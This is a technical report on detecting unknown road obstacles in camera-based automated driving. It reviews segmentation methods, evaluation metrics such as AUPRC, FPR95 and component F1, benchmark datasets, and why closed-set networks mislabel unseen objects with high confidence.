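# Detecting Unknown Road Obstacles in Automated Driving: Segmentation Methods, Evidence and Safety

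## What counts as an unknown road obstacle?

Automated vehicles drive themselves for some or all of a journey, and most rely at least partly on cameras to detect what lies ahead. Neural networks identify what the camera images show, such as road, cars and pedestrians. Engineers train these networks on images that people have labelled by hand from a fixed list of categories, which is short compared with the variety of things that turn up on roads. Detecting unknown road obstacles means noticing objects in the vehicle's path that don't belong to any category on the list.

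Many such objects are lost cargo. *Man killed after portable toilet falls from truck onto interstate* (Williams, 2026) reports the death of a 56-year-old man on Interstate 49 in Arkansas. In September 2026, a mattress fell from a trailer onto a German federal road, and a motorcyclist who braked hard for it lost control (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Ladung nicht gesichert*). For a sense of scale, *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites older national figures of 25,000 debris crashes a year in the United States as of 2004 and about 150 deaths from lost cargo in 2011.

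### From a lost sofa to the brakes

Suppose a sofa has fallen off a trailer and lies across one lane of a motorway, and an automated car approaches at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second. Under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 80 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage, so the system has to detect the sofa from roughly 100 metres away. At that range, in a camera like the one Pinggera and colleagues used, a sofa two metres wide and 80 cm high measures about 46 by 18 pixels, which is fewer than a thousand of the image's two million pixels.

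In a modular driving system, the perception module first labels the scene in the image and locates objects in space. The prediction module then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planning module chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of those positions, and a controller converts the plan into steering and brake pressure.

An early mistake affects every later stage. If perception labels the sofa as road, prediction receives no object, planning treats the lane as empty and the brakes get no command. If perception labels it as a car, the vehicle will probably try to avoid it, but prediction may forecast that it will pull away with the traffic. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 78 datasets, classes the detection of obstacles and of unseen objects as perception tasks. Most of the research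 has stayed within perception, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) found little work on what planning should do with the result.

### A list of 19 classes

Camera perception relies heavily on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to one class. The classes come from the training data, which in this field is usually Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced 5,000 finely labelled street images, mostly from German cities. Labelling and checking each image took more than an hour and a half on average. The dataset defines 30 classes, of which 19 are used for evaluation: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle.

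For each pixel, a typical network computes 19 raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the pixel takes the class with the highest probability. The 19 probabilities always add up to one, with no option for "none of these", so the network must label a sofa pixel as road, car, wall or another class on the list. This is called a closed-set model. The limitation remains despite many improvements in accuracy. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still begins its argument with a closed-set model that misses obstacles on the road.

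The other eleven Cityscapes classes count as "void" in every evaluation, according to Cityscapes' *dataset overview*. One of them, "dynamic", covers movable things without a class of their own, such as trash bins, buggies, luggage, animals, chairs and tables. A sofa would also belong there. When Cordts and colleagues trained their own networks, they ignored void pixels, so a wrong answer on such a pixel led to no correction. A network trained this way may have processed many images of chairs outside cafés without ever being trained to assign them a particular class. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, an influential benchmark, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that void regions are not strictly new to the model, since they were in the training images.

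Many driving systems also run object detectors, which draw a box around each object of a predefined category. Boxes separate one car from the next, which is necessary for predicting how each will move, whereas semantic segmentation merges two cars that touch in the image into a single region. But a detector outputs nothing for an object it fails to recognise. Because segmentation labels every pixel of the lane ahead, even an object without a class leaves some trace, perhaps a wrong label or a ragged hole in the road region, and many methods for finding unknown objects start from such traces. Segmentation masks also follow an object's outline. A ladder lying diagonally across a lane fills only a small part of its box, so a planner that treats the whole box as blocked may brake even though part of that area is drivable.

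### Two questions and one muddled word

Research on the problem has two roots, one of which is the detection of lost cargo. Pinggera and colleagues, most of them at the carmaker Daimler, recorded 112 stereo video sequences of streets with objects such as a pallet and a football lying or rolling on them. They did not try to recognise the objects, reasoning that the usual machine-learning methods were hard to apply directly because the type of object is unknown by definition. Instead, they tested patch by patch whether the stereo images fitted a drivable surface or something steeper, and found obstacles 5 cm high 20 metres away with few false alarms. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), a follow-up from the same year, combined a neural network's output with the stereo result.

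The other root is novelty detection in image classification, which aimed to decide whether a whole picture came from outside the training data. Chan and colleagues recount that researchers typically tested their methods by mixing two image collections, such as MNIST's handwritten digits and FashionMNIST's items of clothing, and checking whether a score could separate them. WildDash, a 2018 driving benchmark, applied the idea to road scenes by including whole images that did not belong, such as pictures of a beach. The sofa differs because nearly everything around it is ordinary. Moving from images to pixels required few new methods, since most scores devised for a whole image can be computed at each pixel instead, although this does not guarantee that they work well there.

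One group of researchers therefore wanted to identify what a car must not hit, and the other what a model had not learned. Chan and colleagues made these separate tasks. Obstacle segmentation covers only the road and separates the drivable area from anything that blocks it, whatever the category. Anomaly segmentation covers the whole image and finds objects of unseen categories. A broken-down lorry in the lane matters only for obstacle segmentation, a sofa on a front lawn only for anomaly segmentation, and a sofa on the motorway for both.

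The second task depends on knowing where the road is. Shoeb and colleagues point out that in practice the road region often comes from another segmentation network, which reduces the task to telling foreground from background. But if that network leaves the sofa's patch out of the road region, the obstacle can be excluded before the search begins.

The terms are less consistent than the tasks. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. Shoeb and colleagues use the word only for rare instances of known classes, such as an unusual type of vehicle, and call objects from unknown categories out-of-distribution, or OoD; they add that no definition of OoD is universally accepted. Huang and colleagues use "anomaly" for seven kinds of abnormality, including accidents, bad weather and potholes. Definitions also differ among the newest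 datasets. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, count as anomalies only unknown physical obstacles that pose a collision or navigation risk, on the drivable surface or right beside it, and leave out benches and bus shelters farther away. Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026), in *WayPOP*, add a single label, "unknown", for every object outside the list of known classes, regardless of risk, including objects on the sidewalk.

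In this report, an unknown object is one that fits none of the classes in the training data, wherever it is. Chan and colleagues call this an "anomaly", and Shoeb and colleagues call it an "OoD object". This report uses "anomaly" only in established names such as "anomaly score". A road obstacle is any object on the drivable surface that a vehicle should not hit, whether its class is known or unknown. Whether an object is unknown depends on the model's list of classes. If a sofa class is added with enough labelled examples, a sofa becomes a known object, but a vehicle should still not hit it.

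Domain shift differs from an unknown obstacle in that a change in camera, weather, light or place alters how known things look without adding a new class. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record Cityscapes in heavy rain or snow, so a wet motorway at night looks different from a Cityscapes model's training images even when every object on it belongs to a known class. A detector meant to respond to objects can easily respond to domain shift instead. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an anomaly detector that separated clean roads from damaged ones almost perfectly. But the clean roads all came from Cityscapes and the damaged ones from another dataset, recorded with other cameras in other countries, and the detector also raised false alarms on lane markings. The paper concludes that the detector had learned to tell the two datasets apart rather than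 to recognise damage.

### Hard cases

Chan and colleagues give the rickshaw as an example of a fuzzy border. The Cityscapes definition of a car includes vans with one continuous body, so it might just include a motor rickshaw. The definition of a motorcycle includes scooters, which many motor rickshaws resemble from the front. An annotator could reasonably choose either label, or neither. The choice hardly matters for a rickshaw in the lane ahead, because it is a road obstacle in any case. Chan and colleagues cite such borders as one reason for adding the obstacle task.

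An overturned lorry is a more troubling case. The Cityscapes definition of a truck does not specify which way up it is, so the lorry belongs to a known class, although anything it has spilled may not. Shoeb and colleagues would still call the lorry an anomaly. Huang and colleagues reason in the same way about a fallen tree, which belongs to a familiar category (vegetation) but is in a problematic position. A network that has learned trucks from upright examples may well fail to recognise one that shows its underside. A detector designed only for unknown objects could then miss the lorry and still work as defined, and a test made up only of unknown objects would not reveal the failure.

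A car in an odd colour is simpler. Chan and colleagues exclude it from their anomalies by name, because it is still a car.

A painting on the asphalt may look unusual, but there is nothing for a car to hit. The Cityscapes class "road" includes road markings, and Chan and colleagues label parts of the road that merely look different as "not obstacle". A method that relies on appearance alone will still tend to flag the painting. Pinggera and colleagues noted this fault in an earlier detector, which compared each patch with the learned appearance of the road and so reacted to harmless flat objects. They treated some very flat objects, under 5 cm high, as non-hazardous. Height is a reasonable guide to what a car can roll over, but judging by height alone would miss the danger of a board with nails in it.

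A child in a costume counts as a person under the Cityscapes definition, which covers all humans who would mainly rely on their legs to move, including babies, and does not mention clothing. Practice has been less consistent. Pinggera and colleagues' LostAndFound dataset marks children as obstacles but not other people, and Chan and colleagues removed the images with children before using it to test methods for unknown objects. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists humans among that dataset's object groups, alongside a group called "random non-hazards". Shoeb and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent. They use a pedestrian in an unknown outfit to illustrate how a vehicle should interpret an OoD detection, although by their own definitions such a person is a rare instance of a known class. For the vehicle, labelling this pedestrian "unknown" would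 be better than "road" but worse than "person", because a person, unlike an object such as a sofa, may step sideways at any moment.

Snow covering the road is domain shift, because the surface is still road and the car may drive on it with care. For this reason, Chan and colleagues excluded 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, including snowstorms, from their main obstacle results. A slab of ice that slid off a lorry's roof is an unknown road obstacle, even on a snow-covered road, because none of the 19 classes covers it and no car should hit it.

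## How is success at finding unknown obstacles measured?

A method for finding unknown objects usually produces an anomaly score map, which gives every pixel of the camera image a number. A higher number is meant to indicate that the pixel is more likely to belong to an unknown object. One of the simplest scores, maximum softmax, is one minus the highest of the network's 19 class probabilities, so a pixel that the network labels "road" with 97% probability scores 0.03. To turn the map into a decision, someone chooses a threshold δ, and the system flags every pixel that scores above it.

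With a low threshold, the system flags more of the sofa on the motorway, but also more shadows and manhole covers. Two ratios describe this trade-off, and both change with δ:

precision(δ) = correctly flagged pixels / all flagged pixels

recall(δ) = correctly flagged pixels / all unknown pixels

As the threshold falls, recall climbs from 0 to 1 and precision tends to drop. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it, roughly ∫ precision d(recall), is the AUPRC. Many papers call it average precision, or AP. It covers all thresholds in one number, and a perfect method reaches 100%. The other standard measure, FPR95, fixes recall at 95% and records the false alarms at that point:

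FPR(δ) = wrongly flagged pixels / all normal pixels

FPR95 = FPR(δ′), where recall(δ′) = 0.95

A more familiar measure in machine learning is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. Shoeb and colleagues prefer AUPRC because normal pixels vastly outnumber unknown ones. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that are wrongly flagged, so it can stay low even when most of the flagged pixels are wrong, whereas precision drops. They also pool the pixels of all test images instead of averaging over images, so a single threshold has to work for every image, from dry asphalt to snow.

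### What a false positive rate looks like in an image

RoadObstacle21, a test set that Chan and colleagues published as part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, shows how misleading a small percentage can be. Its images measure 1920 by 1080 pixels. On average, obstacles cover 0.12% of an image and the road around them 39.08%, which is about 2,490 and 810,000 pixels. At 95% recall, precision follows directly from the false positive rate:

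precision = 0.95 × 2,490 / (0.95 × 2,490 + FPR95 × 810,000)

Maximum softmax has an FPR95 of 16.6% on this set, which means it flags about 2,370 obstacle pixels correctly and 134,000 road pixels wrongly. Its precision is therefore about 1.7%, so some 98 of every 100 flagged pixels are ordinary road. Shoeb and colleagues list an FPR95 of 0.08% for RbA, a much later method. That leaves about 650 wrongly flagged pixels and a precision of about 78%.

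The same FPR95 can also correspond to different precision on different datasets, depending on how much of the image the unknown objects fill. An FPR95 of 1% corresponds to a precision of 23% on RoadObstacle21 but 94% on its sister dataset, RoadAnomaly21, where unknown objects fill nearly 14% of the pixels.

AUPRC has a similar problem. A method that assigned scores at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of unknown pixels among those evaluated, which is 0.3% on RoadObstacle21 and 14% on RoadAnomaly21. In Chan and colleagues' results, maximum softmax reaches 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, about fifty times the random level, while an ensemble of several networks reaches 17.7% on RoadAnomaly21, hardly better than chance.

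FPR95 also depends heavily on the few hardest pixels. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison on a subset of LostAndFound, a method called LR has the second-best AUPRC, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%. FPR95 reaches 100% when more than 5% of the unknown pixels score no higher than the lowest-scoring road pixel, because no threshold can then reach 95% recall without flagging the whole road.

In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025) add TPR5, which fixes the false positive rate at 5% and measures recall. They recommend it for applications that need high precision. But 5% is a lenient limit for road images. On RoadObstacle21, it would allow about 40,500 wrongly flagged pixels per image, sixteen times the area of the obstacles.

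### Counting objects instead of pixels

Pixel measures favour large objects because they have more pixels. The smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 18 pixels and the largest 77,435, so the largest counts as much as 4,300 of the smallest. The set contains about 814,000 obstacle pixels, and a method can miss 5% of them, or roughly 40,700, and still reach 95% recall. The sofa at 100 metres covered about 830 pixels, so the method could completely miss 49 obstacles of that size in a set with only 388 obstacle regions.

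Pixel measures favor obstacles that look large in the image, which is a problem for driving. When the distance to an object doubles, its area in the image shrinks to a quarter, so these measures give an obstacle the least weight when it is far away and the car still has time to stop.

Chan and colleagues therefore also score components. A component is a connected group of pixels with the same label, counting diagonal neighbours as connected. For each labelled component k, they take all the predicted components that touch it, K̂(k), and measure the overlap with an adjusted version of intersection over union (IoU), called sIoU:

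sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|

A(k) stands for the pixels of all the other labelled components. Removing them from the union matters when one prediction covers two obstacles. Suppose a method marks two boxes of 100 pixels each, plus the 10 pixels between them, as one region of 210 pixels. Ordinary IoU gives each box 100/210, or 0.48, which might count as a miss. With the other box removed, each gets 100/110, or 0.91. Chan and colleagues argue that identifying which regions are blocked matters more for a vehicle than counting the objects that block them.

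A labelled component counts as found, a true positive (TP), if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ, and as a false negative (FN) otherwise. False alarms need a separate test. For each predicted component k̂, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the fraction of its pixels that lie on labelled obstacles, K(k̂):

PPV(k̂) = |k̂ ∩ K(k̂)| / |k̂|

If the PPV is τ or less, the prediction is a false positive (FP). The F1 score combines the three counts:

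F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The threshold τ sets how well two regions must overlap to count as a match. It is separate from δ, the threshold for flagging a pixel. Because any single τ would be arbitrary, Chan and colleagues average F1 over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

Maximized Entropy, a method trained with stand-in unknown objects, performed best on RoadObstacle21 in 2021. At τ = 0.25, it found 252 of the 388 obstacle regions and raised 151 false alarms, for an F1 of 63.7%. At τ = 0.75, it found only 141 regions and raised 174 false alarms, and F1 fell to 40.1%. F1 averaged 54.2% over all eleven values of τ. The method's AUPRC was 85.1%, even though it missed nearly half the regions (177 of 388) at τ = 0.5.

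Such a miss isn't necessarily dangerous. If a method marks only a fifth of a sofa, the sofa counts as missed at every τ in the range, although a fifth may be enough to make a car brake. F1 also gives a missed obstacle the same weight as a false alarm, which few safety engineers would accept. Mean F1 is useful for ranking methods on small objects, but it doesn't estimate how often a car would hit something.

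Pixel-level and component-level measures can disagree about which method is best. In Shoeb and colleagues' RoadObstacle21 table, RbA has the highest AUPRC, 95.1%, but a mean F1 of only 57.4%. LR has the highest mean F1, 78.4%, with a lower AUPRC of 92.0%. UEM is second on AUPRC, but its mean F1 is only 43.3%. The measures agree better in the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, which compares AP with component F1 across methods on two test sets. A linear fit explains 84% of the variation on one set and 86% on the other. Laskar and colleagues suspect the measures agree better there because the objects in their images vary widely in size.

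### Separate objects

Because sIoU tolerates merged objects, it can't show whether a method distinguishes individual objects, such as two adjacent sheep. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a serious gap, since knowing the individual objects helps a vehicle judge how a scene may change. Chan and colleagues had called distinguishing individual objects irrelevant to the task. They are probably right about two boxes in a lane, as the car has to avoid both anyway. The argument for separating objects is stronger for animals, which can move in different directions.

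OoDIS relabels three existing test sets, 787 images in total, so that every unknown object has its own mask and bounding box. RoadAnomaly21 goes from 262 regions to 739 objects, partly because some images show flocks of sheep. RoadObstacle21 goes from 388 regions to 557 objects, but splitting regions isn't the only cause of the increase. OoDIS uses 412 images for this set, including 85 night and bad-weather images that Chan and colleagues had set aside.

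The main measure is also called AP, but it scores objects instead of pixels. Each predicted object has a confidence value and counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled object passes a threshold. Varying the confidence cutoff gives a precision-recall curve. AP50 is the area under that curve at an IoU threshold of 50%, and AP is the average area over thresholds from 50% to 95%. Small objects count as much as large ones, and the evaluation includes objects of only 10 pixels.

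These requirements are much stricter, so the scores are low. UGainS, the best of the three methods that Nekrasov and colleagues tested, reached an AP of 25.2%. Its AP was 8.5% for objects under 1,000 pixels and 34.4% for those between 1,000 and 10,000. Mask2Anomaly, another method, scored 1.3% and 30.3% on the same two size groups. The sofa at 100 metres would belong to the group under 1,000 pixels.

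### The test images

The datasets differ in what they show and in which part of the image counts toward the score. The last column of this table gives the precision that an FPR95 of 1% would imply, calculated from the pixel shares that Chan et al. and Laskar et al. report.

| Dataset | Test images | Unknown objects | Conditions | Evaluated area | Precision if FPR95 is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
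| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 1,709 regions, 7 types | Clear weather, Germany | Road only | 43% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Pasted animals and household items | Cityscapes streets | Road and surroundings | 70% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Mostly lost cargo | Clear weather, Germany | Road and surroundings | 21% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 regions, 26 types | Clear weather and snow, worldwide | Road and surroundings | 94% |
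| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 regions, 31 types | Clear weather, snow and night, Germany and Switzerland | Road only | 23% |
| ISSU, static test set | 980 | Debris, animals, traffic cones, deep potholes | Day and low light, India | Either | 70% (whole image) |

LostAndFound, the 2016 dataset from Pinggera and colleagues, has labels only for the free road and the obstacles on it. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) lists 1,068 test images and 37 obstacle types for the whole dataset, while Chan and colleagues list 1,203 test images and nine types, presumably because they group the objects more broadly. Chan and colleagues created the NoKnown subset by removing scenes with children, bicycles and faulty labels. Its many images vary little because they are closely spaced frames from videos of only 12 scenes, and many show the same object on the same street at almost the same distance.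 The camera and setting also match those of Cityscapes, which makes the test easier for a network trained on Cityscapes.

Fishyscapes uses both pasted-in and real objects. Its Static part pastes objects from Pascal VOC, a general image collection, into Cityscapes images. Their sizes and positions are random, but mammals are placed more often in the lower half and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. The Web part does the same with objects from the internet, but Zhao and colleagues note that it has had no update since August 2022. The Lost & Found part uses real images from the LostAndFound dataset, with fewer near-duplicates than the original and labels that extend beyond the road.

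Pasting objects into images makes it easy to produce many test images, but a method may learn to detect the pasting instead of the object. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their survey for this reason, since many methods train on objects pasted in much the same way. The best AP in Laskar and colleagues' overview is 96.8% on the Static part and 74.8% on the real images. This gap is consistent with methods detecting the pasting but doesn't prove it, because the pasted objects also cover about nine times as much of the image, which by itself makes a high AP easier to reach.

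Chan and colleagues collected the RoadAnomaly21 images from the web. Each image shows a different scene, and none of the objects were placed there for the dataset. The annotators judged each object by the Cityscapes class definitions. They marked mountains, water in the background, street lights and ambiguous cases as void, so those pixels are excluded from the evaluation. At least three people reviewed each image.

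For RoadObstacle21, the researchers put objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads. The obstacle task also covers known objects, but they chose only objects that are unknown to a model trained on Cityscapes. A high score on RoadObstacle21 therefore doesn't show whether a method can detect known objects such as an overturned lorry or a lost bicycle.

Another limitation of these datasets is that they distinguish only unknown from normal, so a method could mistake every pedestrian for a pole and still score perfectly. The ISSU dataset of Laskar and colleagues labels the 19 Cityscapes classes and the unknown objects in the same images, all from Indian roads. Its 3,436 training images contain none of the objects that count as anomalies. Researchers can train a method on either these images or Cityscapes and test it on Indian roads. Comparing the results separates the effect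 of domain shift from that of unknown objects. A second test set consists of frames from dashcam videos.

Laskar and colleagues label an unknown object as an anomaly only if it is on the road or within about two metres of it and could damage a vehicle or force it to change course. Unknown objects farther away are labelled void and left out of the evaluation. So are auto-rickshaws and banners, which are outside the 19 classes but too common in India to count as anomalies. Deep potholes and holes dug for roadworks count as anomalies, even though they aren't objects in the usual sense. The evaluation ignores anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels.

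Laskar and colleagues use both kinds of label to measure how an anomaly detector affects ordinary segmentation. They first compute the mean IoU of the known classes alone, then open-IoU, which also penalises known pixels that the detector wrongly flags and unknown pixels that it misses. The gap between the two values measures how much segmentation worsens when unknown objects are present. However, a detector that never flags anything has no gap, so open-IoU is meaningful only alongside recall.

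Newer work tends to report several of these measures together. *SAFe* (2026), a method paper, uses both SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets as well as OoDIS, ISSU and PANIC. PANIC also sorts the unknown objects into categories. The DriveOSS dataset of Yan and colleagues now offers the same combination of known and unknown labels in 3D.

### Rules that change the score

SegmentMeIfYouCan publishes its test images but keeps their labels private. Teams submit predictions, and a server scores them for a public leaderboard. To check their software, teams get 10 labelled images for the anomaly task and 30 for the obstacle task, but Chan and colleagues advise against tuning a method on so few. Fishyscapes also hides its test labels, whereas anyone can download those of LostAndFound and tune a method to them. Hidden labels make such tuning harder but don't prevent it, since a team can submit many variants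 and keep the best one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that methods may still overfit to their benchmark, and they warn against treating a good score as proof that a system is safe to use on the road.

RoadObstacle21 scores only the pixels on the road. This excludes about 61% of the pixels in an average image, including the pavements, shopfronts and trees where false alarms are likely. Human annotators outline the road, which a car would have to find itself. Laskar and colleagues found that scores can fall steeply when the rest of the image is included.

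The component measures also need a definite choice of δ. By default, the benchmark picks the value that works best on the test labels:

δ* = the δ that maximises 2 · precision(δ) · recall(δ) / (precision(δ) + recall(δ))

No car could choose its threshold this way, because it would need to know where the obstacles are. Chan and colleagues checked how much the choice matters and found that δ* usually comes close to the best mean F1 a method can reach at any threshold. The largest shortfall on RoadObstacle21 was 4.1 percentage points, for maximum softmax. The default is therefore a fair way to compare methods, but it probably overstates how well each would perform with a threshold fixed in advance. FPR95 has the same weakness, because finding the threshold that gives 95% recall requires the labels. Teams may submit finished masks instead of using the default, and some methods avoid choosing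 a threshold. *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024), for example, converts the anomaly scores into prompts for a second model, which outlines whole objects.

Before counting components, the default procedure also deletes every predicted region smaller than 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 or 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21. Chan and colleagues write that they based these limits on the smallest labelled regions, but those regions measure 18 and 122 pixels, so the filter would remove even a perfect detection of them. With the camera from the sofa example, a box 30 cm wide and high covers about 48 pixels at 100 metres, so the filter would remove a perfect detection of it too.

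The filter has a large effect on the obstacle results. Without it, Maximized Entropy misses the same 177 regions at τ = 0.5, but its false alarms rise from 158 to 758 and its mean F1 drops from 54.2% to 30.3%. With the filter, SynBoost and road inpainting score almost the same, at 40.4% and 40.2%, but without it they score 19.2% and 9.3%. A real system could reasonably discard tiny regions too, but its designers would have to set the size limit without seeing the ground truth. On RoadAnomaly21, the filter makes almost no difference for most methods.

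None of these scores includes computing time, so two methods with the same AUPRC may differ greatly in whether a vehicle could use them. Chan and colleagues measured computing time separately, on a graphics card that is now dated, and found that Maximized Entropy took 1.07 seconds per image and the slowest method took 63.6 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 36 metres in 1.07 seconds.

### Scores that don't match

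Published component scores for the same method can differ between sources. Chan and colleagues' 2021 paper reports a mean F1 of 54.2% for Maximized Entropy on RoadObstacle21, while Shoeb and colleagues' 2025 survey reports 48.5%. Both report the same AUPRC, average sIoU and average PPV, apart from rounding, so the detections are almost certainly the same, and the difference probably comes from how each source computed or averaged F1. Maximum softmax shows the same pattern, with 6.9% in the paper and 6.3% in the survey, as does Maximized Entropy on LostAndFound-NoKnown, with 55.0% and 49.9%.

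A gap of almost six points is large enough to change a ranking. In Shoeb and colleagues' RoadObstacle21 table, five entries have a mean F1 between 50% and 52%, all higher than Maximized Entropy's. Replacing Maximized Entropy's score with the 2021 figure would move it above all five, although it would have found no more obstacles. Component scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same source.

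## Why does a trained network mistake an unseen object for something familiar?

A network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes can label a sofa "road" with a probability of 99% even when nothing went wrong in training. The causes lie in what training rewards, the softmax function, the features the network learns and probably how it uses an object's surroundings. Most experiments that isolate these causes use whole-image classification, where researchers can easily hold out a class and show it to the network later, so their results apply only partly to road scenes.

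### Training on known classes only

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which at each labelled pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a road pixel, the loss is 0.69 if the network gives "road" a probability of 50%, and only 0.01 if it gives 99%. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over millions of such pixels. Separating road from sidewalk reduces this loss, but separating road from sofa doesn't, because no pixel is labelled "sofa".

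Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider this mistake a basic flaw in any detector built on a classifier of known classes. They argue that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars. In a small test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped so heavily with those for cats that a distance-based score reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

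The problem is worse when a new category looks much like a known one, because the network then tends to give it a familiar label with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

Training normally ignores the void regions, so one remedy is to add a twentieth output for void and use its probability as the anomaly score. Chan and colleagues compared this "void classifier" with maximum softmax. Its AUPRC was higher on RoadAnomaly21 (36.8% against 28.0%) but lower on RoadObstacle21 (9.2% against 15.7%) and LostAndFound-NoKnown (4.4% against 30.1%). The void classifier ran on a weaker segmentation network, so the two methods weren't compared on equal terms. Still, the eleven void classes include caravans, guard rails, bridges and tunnels, and learning to recognise those may do little to help detect a box lying on asphalt.

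### Three pixels

In the softmax formula, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

Suppose a network has three classes: road, sidewalk and wall. An ordinary road pixel has the logits (12, 6, 5). A pixel on the sofa has (5, −1, −2), which is the same list with 7 subtracted from each number. The probability of "road" is the same for both:

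1 / (1 + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) = 0.997

The evidence for "road" is much weaker on the sofa, with a logit of 5 instead of 12, but the evidence for the alternatives is weaker by the same amount. Since the probabilities must add up to one, "road" still gets nearly all of the total. A probability of 0.997 therefore means only that "road" fits far better than "sidewalk" or "wall", not that it fits well.

A third pixel lies on the kerb, where road meets sidewalk, and has the logits (8, 7.9, 0). Its highest probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·¹ + e⁻⁸), or 0.52. A system that flags every pixel with a top probability below 0.9 would flag the kerb but miss the sofa. Real images contain many pixels like this one because they occur along every boundary between two classes.

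Softmax probabilities are often more useful than in the extreme case of the sofa pixel. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that unfamiliar inputs tend to activate a network's features weakly, which shrinks the logits towards zero. If the road pixel's features were half as strong, and the network added no constant terms, its logits would be (6, 3, 2.5), and the smaller differences between them would lower its top probability to 0.93. Pearce and colleagues report that in whole-image tests, softmax confidence typically separates known from unknown images with an AUROC between 75% and 99%, so it does carry information about unfamiliar inputs.

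As a brute-force check, the researchers also trained a network on coarse black-and-white versions of handwritten digits, fed it more than 100 million random patterns, and collected those with the highest confidence. These patterns were noisy, but they all contained shapes resembling digits. Fragments of familiar things produced the high confidence, and a dark, flat piece of cargo might have roughly the same effect on a network trained on roads.

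### Missing features

The layers before the logits turn the image around each pixel into a list of numbers called features, h. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features, zₖ = wₖ · h. Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter that keeps what distinguishes the training classes and removes the rest. Recognizing upholstery, for example, doesn't help a network separate road from wall, so it may never develop a feature that responds to upholstery.

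In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that scores based on logits work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features whose activation exceeded a fixed level. Images of the known classes activated about ten features, compared with about six for images of the four held-out classes.

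In a second experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and held out seven, including cars and sofas. To find the features that depend on the object, they blurred it and left the background sharp. They then examined the held-out image that was least familiar to the network. As the hypothesis predicts, the features that normally respond to an object's presence lowered the largest logit by 6.2, while the other kinds of object-related feature lowered it by only 1.3 in total.

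If a score responds to the absence of familiar features, it should also rate a known object as new when part of it is hidden. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred images. The maximum logit separated held-out objects from intact known ones poorly, with an AUROC of 67.1%, and from blurred known ones even less well, at 54.0%. A car half hidden behind a van could cause a false alarm for the same reason.

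Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the softmax. They trained networks on one of five image collections and used the other four as unknown data. The entropy of the softmax probabilities reached a mean AUROC of 88.4%, while a statistical model of the same features reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, which may become more confident outside the training data or treat ambiguous known images as unknown. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points short of a perfect score to feature overlap, where a known and an unknown image have practically the same features and no later calculation can separate them. Overlap accounted for 0.5 points for handwritten digits and 17.5 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects. This split assumes that the statistical model is accurate, because any error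 in it also counts as overlap.

Li and colleagues used a more direct test. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, and trained a linear classifier on the networks' features to separate known images from unknown ones. A real detector can't be trained on the unknown images it will face, but even with this advantage, the classifier failed to separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. A nonlinear classifier might have done somewhat better, but the remaining error suggests that the features lack much of the necessary information.

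Some of the information that would help to tell known from unknown objects survives until the network's final layer. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights in that layer weaken the features carrying it. Their method uses the features from before and after this weakening, and they found that it needs both to improve detection.

### The surrounding road

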